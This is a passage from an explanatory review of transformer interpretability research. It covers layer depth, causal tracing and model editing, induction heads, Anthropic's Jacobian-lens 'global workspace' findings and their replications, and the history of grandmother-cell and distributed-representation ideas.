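| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% | 85% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73% | 91% | 94% |

These models use between 27% and 57% of their layers for refinement by the first definition, and hardly any by the third. The 7% is probably a measurement error, because the same model scored 75% and 89% on two other question sets, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics are unstable. The finding that models use similar depth for easy and hard problems is more reliable than any particular figure for wasted layers. Both studies used open models well behind the strongest systems of late 2026, which may use their layers differently.

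*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports the same pattern in protein models, where skipping late layers usually changes little. But in one model, ESM3, the layers with the weakest effects were mainly the earliest.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) made a more detailed measurement in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*. For each layer of three recent models, they calculated how strongly every entry of the output responds to a small change in every entry of the input. In Llama 3.1 8B, the layers fell into three regions (0–4, 5–19 and 20–31). They conclude that this kind of division comes largely from the architecture, based on a public checkpoint of another of the models, OLMo 3, from before training began. Anyone who finds bands of layers that look like stages in a trained model should therefore check whether an untrained one has them too.

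Training made the early layers mix and rotate their input much more. It also made the network as a whole sensitive to fewer directions of change in its input. In Llama, only about seven out of 4,096 independent directions had much effect on the final vector.

They also compared the directions each layer writes to most strongly with those the next layer reads most strongly. In a pipeline these should match, but they overlapped only about as much as random directions would. The comparison showed no special channel between neighbouring layers, though it covered only the 64 strongest directions, so the layers may still communicate along weaker ones.

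### Facts with an address

If each stage of reasoning has its own place in the network, each fact may have one too. The way an MLP computes its output makes this seem plausible. Its first matrix compares the incoming vector with a set of patterns, and its second adds a stored vector for each pattern that matches. Geva and colleagues called the patterns keys and the stored vectors values. On this view, a fact about Paris is an entry in some layer's memory, and a researcher who finds the entry should be able to change it.

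Meng and colleagues developed a method for finding such entries, called Causal Tracing, which Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, explain with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. Run the prompt normally and save the internal vectors. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the token vectors of "The Space Needle" and run it again. The probability drops to 0.001.
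3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back the saved vectors at one token, for a few neighbouring layers.

The more the third run restores "Seattle", the more information about the answer those vectors contain. On average, the method pointed to MLPs in the early and middle layers. Meng and colleagues therefore built an editing method, ROME, that changes one of these MLPs, by default the one in layer 6 of GPT-J's 28 layers. ROME adds a matrix u vᵀ to the MLP's output matrix, where v responds to the subject and u writes the new answer. It worked very well, which seemed to confirm that the facts were in those MLPs.

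Hase and colleagues checked this fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and found that tracing placed many of them outside the layers that such methods edit, for example in layers 1–3 or 16–20. Then they edited each fact at nine different layers and scored the result:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. If a fact is easiest to change where it is stored, a strong tracing effect at a layer should go with a high score there. At layer 6 the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the scores. Adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

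ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last. The variation behind the 94.7% is therefore probably mostly the difference between the last layer and the rest, rather than large differences among the other layers, and that leaves little for tracing to predict. The original inference still fails, because if an edit succeeds at almost any layer, its success at layer 6 is no evidence that the fact was stored there.

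The residual stream may explain this, because an edit only has to write the new answer strongly enough into a sum that all later layers can read. It doesn't have to be made where the old answer entered. The sentiment neuron was a similar case, since setting it changed the reviews even though the network also stored sentiment elsewhere.

Hase and colleagues tried to give Causal Tracing a better chance by changing the editing task to resemble it. In one version, they added noise to the subject and edited the model to recover the true answer. Tracing results were then somewhat related to editing success, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than following them. They still consider Causal Tracing a reasonable way to study where information is, but they object to inferring from it where to intervene. Many studies had made that inference when they edited the suggested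 place, saw the behaviour change and didn't try anywhere else.

### Steps that do depend on order

Some computations in a transformer do have successive steps. The induction head is the clearest example. Suppose a text contains "grey cat" and later "grey" again. In an early layer, a head at "cat" attends to the previous token and adds to the residual stream the information that "grey" came before. In a later layer, a head at the second "grey" uses that information to attend to "cat" and copy it. The order matters because the second head can't locate "cat" this way until the first has added the information.

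Elhage and colleagues tested this on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. The heads still found the right positions. In their two-layer model, only a few heads took part in processing such a sequence. A later correction to the article added one more early head, which attends to several preceding tokens.

Larger models also have sequences of this kind. Csordás and colleagues removed one layer's contribution from the input of each later layer separately, and found scattered pairs of layers, often far apart, in which the later layer builds on the earlier one. The two layers in a pair are successive steps in the computation, even with a dozen unrelated layers between them.

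The best example of reasoning in stages is the two-step question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made Llama name the capital of a different state, so the model was using "Texas" as an intermediate answer. A probe could not have shown that the model used it.

This can be true even though the depth score didn't rise with the number of steps in a question. A model may always identify things like the state in earlier layers and look up their properties in later ones. It would then solve a two-step question in order, but have no spare layers for a third or fourth step. The depth score also averages over whole layers, so it could easily miss a few hundred neurons that work in sequence. Csordás and colleagues found their two-step example less clear than their arithmetic one. In the arithmetic example, every number remained important until about the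 middle of the network, and later steps didn't use later layers.

The architecture doesn't force models to use their depth in this fixed way. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on mathematics, later steps of a calculation did use deeper layers. The effect was strongest in a design that applies the same layers repeatedly, so that a skill learned at one depth is available at others. Training this design to predict only the answers, rather than the questions as well, raised its accuracy from 36% to 63% on multiplication and division problems longer than those it had trained on. The same change raised an ordinary transformer's accuracy from 41% to 48%.

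## Whether the global workspace account is a finding or a new simplified picture

When Llama named the capital of the state containing Dallas, it used "Texas" as an unwritten intermediate answer. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that many such intermediate answers share a common format in Claude models. They describe a small set of internal representations that a model can put into words, keep active on request and reason with, though most of its processing does not involve them.

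They compare this set with the global workspace of neuroscience. In that theory, the brain contains many specialised processors that work mostly in parallel and in isolation. Information becomes conscious, meaning that a person can report it and reason with it, when it enters a shared, limited-capacity workspace that the other processors can read. The workspace is as easy to picture as a lookup or a pipeline, so it matters what the experiments measured.

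### How the Jacobian lens works

The logit lens reads a middle layer as though it were the last one. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, instead estimates what an activation in a middle layer tends to make the model say, now or later in the text. Gurnee and colleagues compute it once for each layer:

1. They take the residual stream h_ℓ,t after layer ℓ at position t of some text.
2. They work out how a tiny change in each of its entries would change each entry of the final vector h_final,t′, at the same position and at all later ones. These rates of change form a matrix called the Jacobian.
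3. They average the matrices over positions and over 1,000 texts that resemble training data.

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

To read an activation, they multiply it by this average and then score the vocabulary as the model does at the end:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Sorting the scores gives a ranked list of words. Without J_ℓ, this is the logit lens.

In the worked example, the logit lens read the stream after attention, (3, 1), as 67% "dog" because it left out the neuron that was about to produce "mouse". While that neuron is active, adding 1 to either entry of the stream increases what the neuron adds to the second entry of the final vector by 3. If the neuron is active in half of the texts, and we leave out the other neuron, the later positions and the rescaling, the averaged matrix turns (3, 1) into (3, 7), and the J-lens gives "mouse" 98%. The true final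 vector is (3, 4), so the J-lens finds the right word but gives it too high a score. If the neuron were active in fewer than one text in six, "dog" would come first again.

The averaging is meant to keep what a direction generally makes the model say and drop its particular use in one text, but it also loses a great deal. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) measured this in Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 64 layers. Across 39 layers, the averaged map's top-ranked word matched the model's final prediction only 2% of the time. The same map still carried the concept "Italy" in a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". The effects of most directions vary from text to text and cancel out, but a few are consistent enough to remain after averaging.

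Each word in the vocabulary has a direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector. There are more of these vectors than dimensions, so together they may span the whole residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activations that are weighted sums of only a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. The J-space resembles a sparse autoencoder whose directions come from the model's vocabulary instead of from training.

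### Swapping an unspoken concept

One prompt reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, "spider" appears in the lens's list, though it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To find out whether the model uses it, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged it for "ant":

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

The columns of V are the J-lens vectors for the two words, c holds the activation's coordinates along them, and σ swaps the two coordinates. The rest of the activation stays the same. The swap changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions with randomly chosen replacements, it produced the answer matching the replacement 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

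Swapping the intermediate worked at layers about 17% earlier than swapping the answers, so the model seems to use "spider" before it computes "8". This makes it less likely that the swap worked only because the vector for "ant" already contained some "6".

Other directions might carry the intermediate equally well. To check this, the researchers built a representation of each intermediate without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied it in different ways. They then split this representation into a part inside the J-space and the remainder, and swapped each separately on 90 questions:

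| What they swapped | Answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 60% |
| The part inside the J-space | 61% |
| The part outside it | 28% |
| The part outside it, with the concept's J-space coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

The inside part accounted for only about 10–15% of the representation's variance but produced most of the effect. The last row shows that even the outside part worked mainly by changing the J-space in later layers. This control is the best evidence that the lens finds something the model uses.

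A workspace should also make the same content available for many purposes. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, the swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the model handles small numbers outside the workspace or whether the lens has the wrong directions for them.

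### Suppressing the workspace

The researchers then removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell nearly to zero, while predictions of ordinary text changed much less.

On 14 tasks, Sonnet 4.5 without these directions did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, finding answers in a passage, and judging sentiment or grammar. Its scores on translation, summaries, analogies and sonnets fell well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Its scores on school mathematics fell less when it could write out its steps, presumably because it could keep intermediate results in the text.

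A more specific test used eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model identified a Spanish passage as French and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as an author in that language. It still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The model must therefore also represent the language in some form that the swap didn't change.

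Gurnee and colleagues describe the surviving tasks as automatic and the others as flexible. This distinction is less clear than the experiments. They count one-step factual recall as automatic, but scores on TriviaQA, a trivia quiz, were among those that fell. They also suggest that automatic tasks could be defined as those that don't need the J-space, which would make the claim about automatic tasks true by definition. They acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need it.

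The J-space is small by two measures. About 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once in the workspace layers, and they explain at most 10% more of the variance in activations than random directions do. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on Hugging Face, notes that this is not 10% of the model's dimensions, and that variance doesn't directly measure information. The 25 vectors also overlap in meaning. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of the words read so far at any point, and only one or two in any single layer.

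### How far the analogy goes

Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that Claude has the whole architecture that global workspace theory ascribes to the brain. They found no clearly separate processors competing for entry, and Claude broadcasts in one pass through the layers, whereas the brain's workspace depends on signals that loop back. They don't know what causes a representation to enter the J-space, and they take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience.

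Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache are the most enthusiastic of the outside experts Anthropic invited to comment. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they call the finding "a landmark in consciousness research". They helped develop the neuronal version of the theory, so they know its predictions but also have a stake in it. They regard the J-space as an analogue of the workspace and think it emerged because it was useful. They also list differences, including the model's lack of self-sustaining activity, a body and lasting memories of past events. In their theory, workspace neurons are a distinct population, while the J-space consists of directions in units that also carry the model's other representations.

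In their first draft, they objected that nobody had shown "ignition", the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues then fed the model blends of two countries' token vectors. In early layers, the activation varied smoothly with the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched sharply between them. This resembles ignition, but it doesn't show that concepts compete for limited capacity.

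In the same collection, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, separate three claims that the word "workspace" tends to merge:

- Some representations are available for report and reasoning.
- These representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and what happens next.
- The stream is a workspace in the full sense, which connects specialised modules and broadcasts to all of them.

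They find the evidence strong for the first claim and suggestive for the second. Perhaps some representations are available for arithmetic and others for creative writing, through largely unrelated mechanisms. The lens would list both together because it selects any direction that promotes future words. For the same reason, they point out, the finding that J-lens vectors have unusually wide influence could be partly due to how the researchers found them.

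*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists a global workspace in a language model on its own as "Debated".

### Attempts to replicate it

Anthropic also asked for a public review from Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Nanda accepts that models have a "working memory" for intermediate results and that the J-lens is a useful but imperfect way to read it. Nanda offers no strong opinion on the comparison with a global workspace and considers it the paper's least interesting claim.

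Nanda had expected something like this for reasons that didn't come from neuroscience. A model that solves a problem in several steps within one pass has to store the intermediate results in the residual stream. If many parts of the model write or read the concept "basketball", sharing one direction is efficient. The model will sometimes have to output the word "basketball" too, so that direction should be related to the one that produces the word. This argument predicts most of what the swaps showed without assuming competition for entry or specialised processors.

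Nanda and two junior researchers repeated many of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, with a lens averaged over only 25 texts:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item the model says it thought of | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Bands of similar layers | Present, but less distinct |
| Concepts shared between languages | Replicated, including the swaps |
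| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate |
| Planned rhymes and arithmetic | Not replicated |

Nanda counts this as a replication of the core claims and suspects the failures came from experimental mistakes or a weaker model. The two-step questions may have been too easy because they used pairs like France and Paris, whose directions are closely related. That is plausible, but Nanda had also found the results on multi-step reasoning, planned rhymes and arithmetic the most persuasive in Claude. The Qwen results support the lens more strongly as a way of reading concepts than as an account of multi-step reasoning.

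The J-lens did worse than the logit lens in an informal test on two small versions of GPT-2. The logit lens was better at recovering the model's own next word at all 11 layers tested in one version and at 22 of 23 in the other. The J-lens also did worse on words further ahead, which it should be good at predicting. This is evidence against treating the J-lens as an improvement in every model. It provides little evidence about a workspace, because the test didn't involve unspoken intermediates or swaps, and models this small do little multi-step reasoning.

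Wang and Reid repeated the experiments on Qwen and on two looped models, which pass through the same layers repeatedly. In all of them, they found representations that the models could put into words and that the researchers could steer. In Huginn, one of the looped models, redirecting a concept that the model had computed itself changed what it said 98% of the time, but it did not name an injected concept in any of 97 attempts. The workspace account groups report and steering together, so this result favours the weaker claim that there is a set of accessible representations with no single mechanism behind them.

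The other looped model, Ouro, shows how a lens can mislead. A lens aimed at the model's final output showed only punctuation for the first three of Ouro's four loops, but lenses aimed at the end of each loop showed meaningful concepts from the second loop on. So when a lens shows nothing meaningful in some layers, it may be because the lens can't read them. Gurnee and colleagues found almost nothing in the first third of Claude's layers, and they leave open whether those layers lack meaningful concepts or the lens can't read them.

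### A readable list and the mechanism behind it

People who studied attention maps and the examples that most activated a neuron often mistook a readable display for the mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues did much more to avoid this mistake. They changed what the lens displayed, checked that the model's answer changed accordingly, and compared the J-space with the rest of the activation. Their evidence is strong enough to count it as a finding that Claude models use some J-space directions as intermediate results.

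The list of words is still a simplification of those results. It can include "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related. The lens can name only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and some lists make no sense to anyone. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the lens as a first-order approximation with a bias, and reports that correcting the bias makes intermediate concepts easier to read. This improvement implies that the original list did not show exactly what the model was using.

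It is harder to tell what the rest of the model does with the workspace's contents. Suppose one part of a network sends another a message, and the network fails when the message is blocked. The receiver might combine the message with its own knowledge, as the workspace theory requires, or it might just pass on an answer the sender had already computed. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) shows that neither accuracy nor ablation can distinguish these cases, and proposes a test that can.

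In their example, the sender holds the fact that Jeff has the football, and the receiver holds the facts that Jeff is in the room and Bill is in the hospital. The researchers replace the sender's message with one from another story, where Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. A receiver that ignores the message will answer "room", one that passes on the sender's finished answer will answer "kitchen", and one that combines the message with its own facts will answer "hospital". In a small model they built around a workspace, the answer was "hospital" 97% of the time. But of two other models that differed only in their training data, one combined information and the other only passed on answers.

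The swap from France to China partly passes this test. The same replacement led to Beijing, Chinese or Asia depending on the question, so it can't have been a single finished answer. It could still have contained traces of all three answers, with the model using the one that fit the question. The comparison of depths is evidence against this for the two-step questions, but the result on Qwen shows that it can happen.

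Descriptions of the work have already started to simplify it further. Anthropic's public summary says that once "France" has "lit up" in the J-space, the model can recall its capital, currency or continent, which sounds more dependable than 76 successes in 192 trials. The survey by Barez and colleagues describes the J-space as the range of layers where the lens works best, but Gurnee and colleagues defined it as a set of activations that exists at every layer. The name makes it easy to mistake a pattern of activity for a place in the network, and someone who learns about the J-space from the survey will look for the wrong thing.

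### Arithmetic in order

The clearest evidence for ordered stages comes from the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which Opus 4.5 answered correctly without writing any steps. Gurnee and colleagues tracked the numbers 21, 42 and 49 through the model's layers, which they rescaled to run from 0 to 100. None of the numbers appeared in the first third. All three then rose in the ranking together and separated only around layer 71. The number 21 reached the top first, 42 reached it about eight layers later, and 49 reached it only in the final layers. Patching activations confirmed that each number affected the result at these depths.

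Nanda found this result especially convincing because the numbers appeared in separate bands of layers, in the expected order. Vectors obtained without the lens gave the same bands, which Nanda counts as significant further support. But the researchers sampled only 25 layers, so eight layers on their scale is only about two samples, and the boundaries may be less sharp than they look. The final answer was also rising before the first step had reached the top. The steps do occur in order, but they overlap much more than they would in a pipeline.

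The same concept can also have different functions at different depths. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage that implied France without naming it, then asked for either that country or a different one. Removing the direction for "France" from the early workspace layers made the model say "France" about five times as often when asked for a different country, but hardly affected its ability to name France when asked to. Removing it from the late workspace layers made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction. The model apparently uses the concept in the early layers to choose an answer and in the late layers to produce the word.

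Gurnee and colleagues call the layers before the workspace "sensory" and those after it "motor". These three bands need to be compared with an untrained network, because Fernando and Guitchounts found that a similar three-part division came largely from the architecture. That objection doesn't apply to the order of 21, 42 and 49, because an untrained network couldn't compute those numbers. But Csordás and colleagues found that later steps of a calculation didn't use later layers in Llama 3.1 70B, and the arithmetic result didn't replicate on Qwen. Using later layers for later steps may therefore be specific to some models.

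## Whether the pictures caused the mistakes

Researchers read attention maps as explanations, named neurons after the inputs that activated them most strongly, and expected each layer to perform its own stage of reasoning. Each of these mistakes resembles a teaching picture, but the picture may not have caused it. If it did, we would expect the picture to be older than the mistake, and people who never learned the picture to have made the mistake less often. We would also expect the researchers who made the mistake to have relied on the picture, and ideally their writing would show this.

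### Stated assumptions, dates and comparison groups

Written assumptions are easiest to find for the neuron picture. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) describes "a plethora of work" that treats one neuron per feature as an axiom. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes early attempts to divide networks into neurons as a homage to the neuron doctrine, the principle that the neuron is the basic unit of the nervous system. But both descriptions come from critics writing after the picture had lost favour. The neuron doctrine is also a weaker claim than the picture, because a cell can be a basic unit without standing for a concept. Researchers who stated the idea themselves were sometimes careful about it. Olah and colleagues, for example, labelled their claims in *Zoom In* speculative.

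Researchers had all three pictures before the transformer lessons did, which is evidence against blaming the lessons for the mistakes. Le and colleagues were looking for a "grandmother neuron" in 2011, six years before the transformer. Bahdanau and colleagues also plotted attention before the transformer, and Vaswani and colleagues published their own plots a year before *The Illustrated Transformer* drew a line from "it" to "animal". Tenney and colleagues took their stages from older language-processing programs, as their title shows. The lessons may still have spread the pictures to newcomers.

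A comparison group is hard to find because nearly everyone who studies transformers has seen the same pictures. The best substitute is people who came to similar questions in other ways, such as neuroscientists, the connectionists of the 1980s, and two groups that studied language models separately.

### The grandmother cell

The phrase "grandmother cell" started as a joke. Barwich (2019) recounts in *The Value of Failure in Science* that the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told MIT students in 1969 about a fictional Russian neurosurgeon. The surgeon treats the hero of Philip Roth's novel *Portnoy's Complaint* by removing the brain cells that encode his mother. The patient still understands what a mother is, but has lost all associations with his own. The surgeon is encouraged and moves on to grandmother cells.

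Neuroscientists soon used the term seriously because it fitted their findings. Single cells responded to some stimuli and not others, cells with similar responses seemed to cluster together, and cells at later stages of vision responded to more complex things. If this pattern continued far enough, there might be a cell that responded only to one person. Few scientists believed that literally. Hubel and Wiesel, whose experiments had done much to make the idea plausible, wrote that "we doubt there is such a cell, but we have no good alternative".

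Barwich thinks the idea of a grandmother cell persisted because there was no alternative. It was concrete and easy to imagine, and the phrase stood in for a mechanism that nobody had. The phrase also blurred the difference between a cell for one particular person and a cell for a whole category, so evidence for one could be mistaken for evidence for the other. Barwich thinks the main harm was that this confusion hid other possible explanations. Agre made a similar complaint about the vocabulary of AI.

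The "Jennifer Aniston neuron" of 2005 seemed to confirm the idea, and science writers quickly linked the two. The researchers who found such neurons disagreed, and put "Sparse but not 'Grandmother-cell' coding" in the title of a later paper. Some of the cells that responded to Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. They argued that a small group of neurons represents a person, and that the same neurons can help represent other people the viewer associates with that person.

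Interpretability researchers didn't always adopt this correction. *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability* (2025) lists "grandmother cells" and "Jennifer Aniston neurons" among the neuroscience discoveries that inspired the earliest work in the field, although nobody had discovered a grandmother cell. This supports Sharkey's view that the field inherited its ideas from brain science, but it inherited the popular version of some of them. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) still treats the existence of such cells as an open question in both neuroscience and AI.

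According to Barwich, neuroscientists changed their views partly because they became able to record from many neurons at once. Interpretability researchers could read every neuron in a network from the start. Yet Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that people studying vision networks repeated much of the same history, from selective units to doubts about whether selectivity matters. A lack of equipment can't explain this. Single neurons may simply be a natural place to start, since they are easy to examine and some have recognisable roles.

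### What connectionists knew by 1986

The connectionists had described the alternative long before deep learning. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) contrasted local representations, which use one unit for each thing, with distributed ones, in which each thing is a pattern over many units and each unit helps to represent many things. They wrote that local representations seemed so natural that many people had come "to simply assume" they were best. They also warned that someone who sets all of a network's connections by hand may feel they understand it, but that this understanding "can often be illusory" if the result depends on the whole pattern. Sanderson and Sun's hand-built Michael Jordan neuron gives viewers the same feeling of understanding.

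Their main technical argument was that vaguer units can store more precise information. Suppose a feature has a position in a space with k dimensions, and each of n units is active when the feature lies inside that unit's zone. If the zones don't overlap, the units can distinguish only about n^(1/k) values along each dimension. In six dimensions, a million units distinguish ten. Now let the zones be large, overlapping balls of radius r. A feature moving along a line changes the set of active units each time it crosses the edge of a zone, so

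accuracy ∝ n r^(k−1)

In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 2⁵ = 32 times as accurate, even though each unit becomes less specific. Hinton and colleagues called this coarse coding.

Coarse coding works only if few features are present at once, because otherwise several fall into the same zone and the units can't distinguish them. In Elhage and colleagues' 2022 toy network, three overlapping arrows likewise worked well only when the features rarely occurred together. The two schemes differ, since coarse coding locates a feature within a space and superposition fits more features into a space than it has dimensions. But readers of the 1986 chapter already had good reason to expect neurons that respond to many different things.

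The chapter appeared in a well-known two-volume collection by Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), which also contained a chapter by Paul Smolensky on relating what single units do to what a whole network represents. Smolensky (1988) later pointed out that even during training, nothing specifies what values the units between input and output should have. Training therefore doesn't assign any of these units a concept to represent.

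In *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, Feldman (1986) still treated the choice between one neuron per concept and fully distributed concepts as a live debate. Distributed representation was also compatible with interpretable neurons. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a network to represent concepts as patterns, and Barez and colleagues note that its neurons encoded interpretable features of those concepts. Someone could accept that "grandmother" is spread over many neurons and still expect one of them to mean "old" and another "female".

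Neuroscience research on mixed selectivity also showed that looking at neurons one by one can miss information. In a 2013 experiment that Hu, Jiang and colleagues cite, researchers recorded neurons in monkeys' prefrontal cortex during memory tasks. After removing each neuron's average preference for one task over another, they could still tell from the whole population's activity which task the monkey was doing.

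Neuroscience research on mixed selectivity could have taught interpretability researchers not to trust single neurons, but it wouldn't have led them to expect a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that neurons with mixed selectivity respond to combinations of task variables, whereas a polysemantic neuron responds to unrelated things. The proposed benefit of mixed selectivity is that activity across different situations varies along more dimensions, while superposition deals with a shortage of dimensions. Researchers would still have had to work out superposition for themselves or learn it from the connectionists.

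Some teaching presented the simple picture along with reasons to doubt it. In the undated slides for his *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, Hinton says that using one neuron per thing is easy to understand and easy to code by hand, but very inefficient for things made of parts. He asks whether we have a neuron for a big, yellow Volkswagen. Barwich, by contrast, mentions that some deep learning teaching resources still worked with the grandmother-cell idea in 2019, but names none of them.

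The neuron picture therefore came to the field from older research, as Sharkey says, but many newcomers may never have read the objections to it.

### Two groups studying the same models

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe how two groups came to study language models with little contact between them. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been analysing neural networks since about 2016. They used attention maps, probes, studies of single neurons and interventions. Their BlackboxNLP workshop began in 2018 and soon became one of the most popular at the main NLP conferences.

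The other group grew out of computer vision. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work on circuits from saliency maps, then the usual method for interpreting image classifiers. In vision, the two approaches were substantially different. But when the group turned to language models in 2021, other researchers were already studying similar questions with similar methods.

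Many newcomers to mechanistic interpretability came from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning altogether, and joined because they worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs and forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing at all, because it might speed up dangerous AI capabilities. NLP researchers often didn't know this work existed, and when it began to appear at academic conferences, they complained that it reinvented known methods. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), mechanistic researchers replied that their more detailed explanations gave deeper insight.

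Probing is an example of how the split could lead researchers to repeat earlier work. NLP researchers had developed controls for misleading probes by 2019, but Heap and colleagues later had to give a similar warning about sparse autoencoders. Saphra and Wiegreffe list other debates that the newer group repeated, including correlation versus causation and simple features versus complex subnetworks.

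Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that popular tutorials and guides to mechanistic interpretability often start their review of language model research in 2021 or 2022. A newcomer who relies on such a guide misses the attention debate, the early work on probing controls, and the work from 1986. This is stronger evidence that teaching contributed to the mistakes than any evidence about the pictures, but it concerns what the reading lists left out.

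The split can't explain where the mistakes came from, because NLP researchers were reading attention maps as explanations and searching for sentiment neurons before the newer group arrived. They also did much of the correcting. Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge that the newer group more often backed its claims about attention patterns with causal experiments, and that it went beyond single attention heads to explain how pairs of heads work together.

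Both writers belong to the NLP side, and Wiegreffe took part in the attention debate. Much of their evidence for the clash comes from social media posts. They don't count how many papers missed earlier work, or how often knowing about that work would have prevented an error. The split probably delayed some corrections, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Claims that passed weak tests

Another explanation, which doesn't depend on pictures or history, is that researchers published claims their experiments hadn't tested properly. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) looked for the assumptions behind causal claims in ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, probing and related methods. Suppose patching one head changes a model's answer. To conclude that this head is part of the normal mechanism, a researcher must assume, among other things, that the patch didn't activate a pathway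 that is usually inactive. Lin and Liu call these identification assumptions, a term from economics.

They found the following in the ten papers:

| What they looked for | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| A section stating the assumptions | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| A test that could refute the causal claim | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| A score, such as faithfulness, standing in for the assumptions | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The two papers that distinguished scores from assumptions were both written to criticise existing methods. One, by Makelov and colleagues, showed that patching a direction can change a model's behaviour as expected even when the model doesn't normally rely on that direction.

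These counts are less damning than they look. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and they warn that the sample can't show how common the problem is. One person coded the papers. Economists expect a formal section on assumptions, but a careful paper in another field may discuss them elsewhere, as six of the ten partly did. The judgment that a paper contains no refuting test is also debatable. Lin and Liu said this of Wang and colleagues' paper on the "Mary" circuit, even though Wang and colleagues had checked what the copying heads wrote as well as where they attended.

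Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers. The coders found no dedicated sections on assumptions, but they read only titles, abstracts and basic details, where such a section could hardly appear. Depending on how disagreements were settled, 19 or 26 of the papers reported a score instead of stating their assumptions. The coders' agreement on this was only 0.43, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The audit supports the claim that leading papers often left their assumptions unstated, but it can't show that stating them would have prevented mistakes.

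One assumption on Lin and Liu's list is close to a teaching picture. They say that experiments that ablate single neurons assume "causal locality", meaning that a concept is located in a few neurons or a small subspace. Their example is Huang and colleagues' test of GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. The example seems unfair, because Huang and colleagues were testing other people's claims about single neurons.

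#### Circuits that recur and circuits that belong to one task

Li and Subramani (2026) tested circuits directly in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* They used two published methods to extract new circuits from five models on six tasks, including addition, logic and the "Mary" task, rather than re-examining the circuits in earlier papers. They took the top 10% of parts for each of 1,000 examples per task, then defined the task's circuit as the parts selected in at least half of those examples.

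A circuit that explains a task should mostly consist of the same parts from one example to the next. It should also matter more to its own task than other tasks' circuits do. The table gives the results for the two extraction methods, EAP-IG first and RelP second:

| | Heads and whole MLPs | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's parts that belong to the task's circuit | 88.6%, 78.4% | 3.9%, 4.5% |
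| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7, 5.4 points | 29.4, 26.8 points |

The circuits made of heads and MLPs recur from example to example, but removing a different task's circuit usually hurts performance about as much as removing the task's own. The neuron circuits are much more specific to one task, but few of their neurons recur across examples. In a check on one model, features from sparse autoencoders behaved much like neurons. Both kinds of circuit usually passed the ordinary test, in which removing the circuit hurts performance on the task more than removing random parts does.

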